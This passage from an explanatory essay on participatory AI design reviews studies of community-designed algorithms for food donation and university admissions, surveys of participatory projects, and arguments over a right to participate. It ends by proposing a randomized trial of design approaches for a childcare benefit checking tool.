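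2. Participants can also write their own scoring rule. They then choose the model that represents them better. Of the 15 who got this far, 10 chose the one the software had learned and 5 chose their own rule.
3. When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organizations. With 100 organizations, first place earns 99 points, second place 98, and so on down to zero. The algorithm adds up the points, giving each stakeholder group a set weight.
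4. A dispatcher sees the highest-scoring organizations and makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its top choices with the dispatchers' decisions. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
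|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organizations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm therefore spread donations more evenly, sent more of them to poor areas, and shortened the drives. But the dispatchers' uneven pattern was an unplanned habit, and almost any consistent attempt to spread the food would have reduced it. Choosing organizations at random gave a Gini index of 32, although it did not favor poor areas. Lee and colleagues did not test an algorithm written by an engineer alone from the nonprofit's stated goals, which might have done just as well. The comparison shows that people without programming experience can design a workable algorithm, but not how much of the improvement came from their participation.

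The test also relied on old records, so it could not show whether organizations would have accepted the food or volunteers would have agreed to the trips. All but one of the participants were white, and none were the people who ate the food. Employees of the recipient organizations spoke for those people instead, because the nonprofit had no contact details for them and the researchers thought they knew too little about how donations worked. The study therefore provides no evidence about designing with people who are disadvantaged in several ways.

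In a second project, people used models to examine a university's past admissions decisions. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberating with AI*, worked with nine master's students and seven faculty members at an American public university. The participants looked at data on 2,207 applicants, chose the facts a model should consider, and saw where its predictions differed from the admissions committee's decisions. They could also look up applicants by two attributes at once, such as gender and ethnicity.

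The students and the faculty disagreed about which errors a model should make. Nearly all the students preferred a model that admitted more people the committee had rejected, which one student described as "erring on the side of giving people a chance". The faculty generally wanted fewer such cases, and one worried about admitting students who could not succeed. The choice of participants could therefore change whom a system admits. But all the students had been admitted themselves, and the study included no rejected applicants, who had the most to lose from a strict model.

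Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the exercise would improve admissions. They considered using students' later outcomes to compare decisions made before and after it, but the university didn't systematically record graduates' jobs and had no information about what happened to rejected applicants. Employers and lenders often have the same problem, since they may discover that they accepted the wrong person but seldom learn how someone they rejected would have done.

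### What do participants gain?

Participants in the food donation project generally liked it. All of them said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in it and in the nonprofit. Eight became more sympathetic to the nonprofit, and four felt more motivated to work with it. One staff member, who had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, learned that many gave as much weight to need.

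One volunteer came to trust the nonprofit less because she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. That was arguably a success, because she learned something true about the organization. In *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, Magana Arango and Shilton distinguish trust, which people have, from trustworthiness, which a system has. A friendly workshop can increase trust in a system that doesn't deserve it, so participants' satisfaction is poor evidence that the system is good.

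These reports may also be too favorable. The researchers who built the algorithm ran the interviews themselves, and 8 of the 23 participants left before the end because their schedules or jobs changed. People with insecure work are more likely to drop out for these reasons, and they may have had a worse experience than those who stayed. In the second loan study, participants found the task mentally demanding, and 17 complained of too much information or too little time. *The Right to AI* (2025), which argues for public participation in AI as a right, warns of "participation fatigue" when people are consulted repeatedly and see no result.

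### Do the people affected live better?

None of these studies measured whether anyone's life improved. The food donation study comes closest, because the algorithm would have sent more food to poor neighborhoods. But Lee and colleagues counted donations per organization, and one pantry in the study served 500 people a month while an after-school program served 20. If both received the same amount of food, each child in the program would get 25 times as much as each pantry client.

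A neighborhood's poverty rate is also a poor measure of who gets to eat. A disabled migrant may live near a well-stocked pantry but be unable to get there while it is open. To find out whether the algorithm helped, researchers would have to ask people in different combined groups how often they skipped meals before and after the nonprofit started using it.

### What surveys of projects record

Magana Arango and Shilton reviewed 95 participatory AI projects from around the world. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, expanded that collection into an atlas of 131 projects. The atlas records the stages at which people took part in each project, and many projects involved them at more than one.

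| Stage | Projects, out of 131 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Training the model | 16 | 12% |
| Developing the model | 9 | 7% |

Taking part at the beginning can matter a great deal, because people can still question whether a system should exist. But if they aren't involved again until the evaluation, engineers alone decide how to turn their goals into data and formulas. For example, if the goal is to "give priority to people in need", engineers could measure need by neighborhood poverty, household income or distance from a shop, and each measure would favor different people.

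*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes a form of participation in which different groups contribute model components and developers combine them into a single system. So far, the researchers have assembled and run these systems themselves, and they state that they have not put collective governance into practice.

The surveys don't show how many projects improved anything. Mushkani's list of what the atlas records about each project includes participants, methods and evidence, but not results. Magana Arango and Shilton don't count outcomes either. Only 57 of their 95 projects described their methods in enough detail to match them to stages of AI development, and they call the link between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven". They found an explicitly feminist approach only in projects based in Latin America, which accounted for six of the 95.

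Neither collection is a representative sample. Magana Arango and Shilton looked for varied projects and stopped when new ones added no further variety. Mushkani relied mainly on English and German websites and included only projects with documented ways for participants to influence decisions. This may be why 39 of the 131 projects were community-led, whereas Delgado and colleagues found that most projects only consulted people. The counts show reasonably well what organizers publish about their work, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often participation succeeds.

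### Why a fair comparison is difficult

*The Right to AI* suggests comparing participatory systems with others on transparency, fairness and public trust. None of the studies described here randomly assigned projects to participatory or ordinary design, or compared two similar projects, only one of which had worked with people disadvantaged in several ways.

A simple comparison of existing projects with and without participation would be misleading, because organizations choose whether to invite it. Those that do may already have more money, more patience or a stronger interest in fairness, and might have built a better system anyway. Many projects, such as a community's first translation system, also have no earlier version to compare with, whereas Raji and Buolamwini could retest face software by running the same photographs through the new versions.

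People also disagree about what counts as success. An admissions model based on the faculty's preferences would probably score better if researchers counted the admitted students who failed, while one based on students' preferences would probably score better if they counted the capable applicants who were turned away. Participants may also change a project's purpose, so that its model no longer does the same task as one built without them.

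Participatory projects usually take longer, and staff look more closely at the system during them, so an ordinary team with the same extra time might find just as many faults. Designers can learn a lot from working with ten disabled migrant women, but they would need to follow hundreds of others to find out whether the system treats such women better.

### Is participation owed to people anyway?

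Some advocates would say that participation can be justified without evidence that it improves systems or lives. Lee and colleagues draw on a democratic idea of legitimacy, in which those who hold authority need the consent of the people they govern and seek it by asking for their views. People don't have to show that elections lead to better budgets before they can vote. Likewise, a single mother whose benefits depend on an algorithm could be entitled to a say in its rules, even if the engineers would have chosen the same rules without her. If she is a migrant without citizenship, she may not be able to vote for the government that runs the system, which makes her claim stronger.

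Participation can't replace elected government, as Birhane and colleagues caution. But lawmakers seldom choose an algorithm's cut-off or which intersectional groups to test it on, and a panel of affected people has at least as good a claim to make those choices as a contractor does.

It is also unclear who should hold such a right. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* argues that people who contribute parts of a system have a legitimate claim on how others use it, and mentions the option of giving larger contributors more say in decisions. That would give the least influence to people with little time or data to offer, who are often disadvantaged in several ways. An intersectional feminist would have more reason to base the right on how much a system affects someone.

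The argument is strongest for public agencies and for software people can't realistically avoid, such as hiring tools, and weaker for optional apps. Even where it holds, it doesn't settle how much participation there should be. Parents wrongly accused of fraud might prefer a quick correction to a year of meetings. An agency that accepts the right to participate would still need evidence to choose between forms of participation and to tell people honestly what their time is likely to achieve.

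### A trial that could work

Researchers could adapt Cowgill and colleagues' experiment by randomizing teams instead of individual engineers. Suppose a national agency wants software to help choose which childcare benefit claims to check. It hires 30 small teams, gives them the same data, deadline and total budget, and assigns ten at random to each of three approaches:

| Approach | What the team gets |
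|---|---|
| Ordinary design | Money for extra testing of its own |
| Information only | Detailed reports of interviews with parents, including some whom the agency had wrongly accused |
| Participation | A paid panel of parents who choose which combined groups to test, set limits on errors and can reject the tool |

The information-only teams would help explain any benefit. Parents might improve a tool because they know things the engineers don't, or because they have the power to insist on changes. If the teams that only read the interviews did as well, agencies could reuse existing interviews and take up less of people's time. If they did worse, that would be evidence that power matters.

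The organizers would recruit the panels through several groups, including small ones run by migrants or disabled people. Before the teams began, a separate group of parents and officials would agree on the measures of success, so that no team could choose the measure on which it expected to do best. If a panel rejected its team's tool, the organizers would keep that team in the comparison and have the agency select claims at random instead of using the tool. Otherwise, the participation group would include only projects whose panels had approved the tool.

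The teams would first test their tools on past claims. These would need to include a random sample that experienced staff had newly checked, because the agency's own records contain little information about claims it never investigated. Tools that met a minimum standard could then go into use, and each new claim would be randomly assigned to one of them. Caseworkers would make the final decisions, and no family would lose payments during a check. Researchers could then count needless investigations and wrongful demands for repayment in each combined group. Six months later, they could ask families about debt, missed meals and health. Independent interviewers would speak to the panel members, including any who had left.

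The number of families needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 20 percent of honest claims from migrant single mothers lead to a needless investigation under ordinary design. The trial would need about 900 such mothers for each approach to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 15 percent, or about 200 for each to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 10 percent. The real numbers would be higher, because claims that go through the same tool are exposed to the same faults, and one unusually good or bad team could distort an average of ten teams.

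A cheaper first trial could be run in a university course. Most of the engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' study were students who wrote their programs as graded homework, and another course could give some of its teams a paid panel. The trial could show within months whether participation makes a model fairer to combined groups, but measuring how participation affects people's lives would still require a trial at a real agency.
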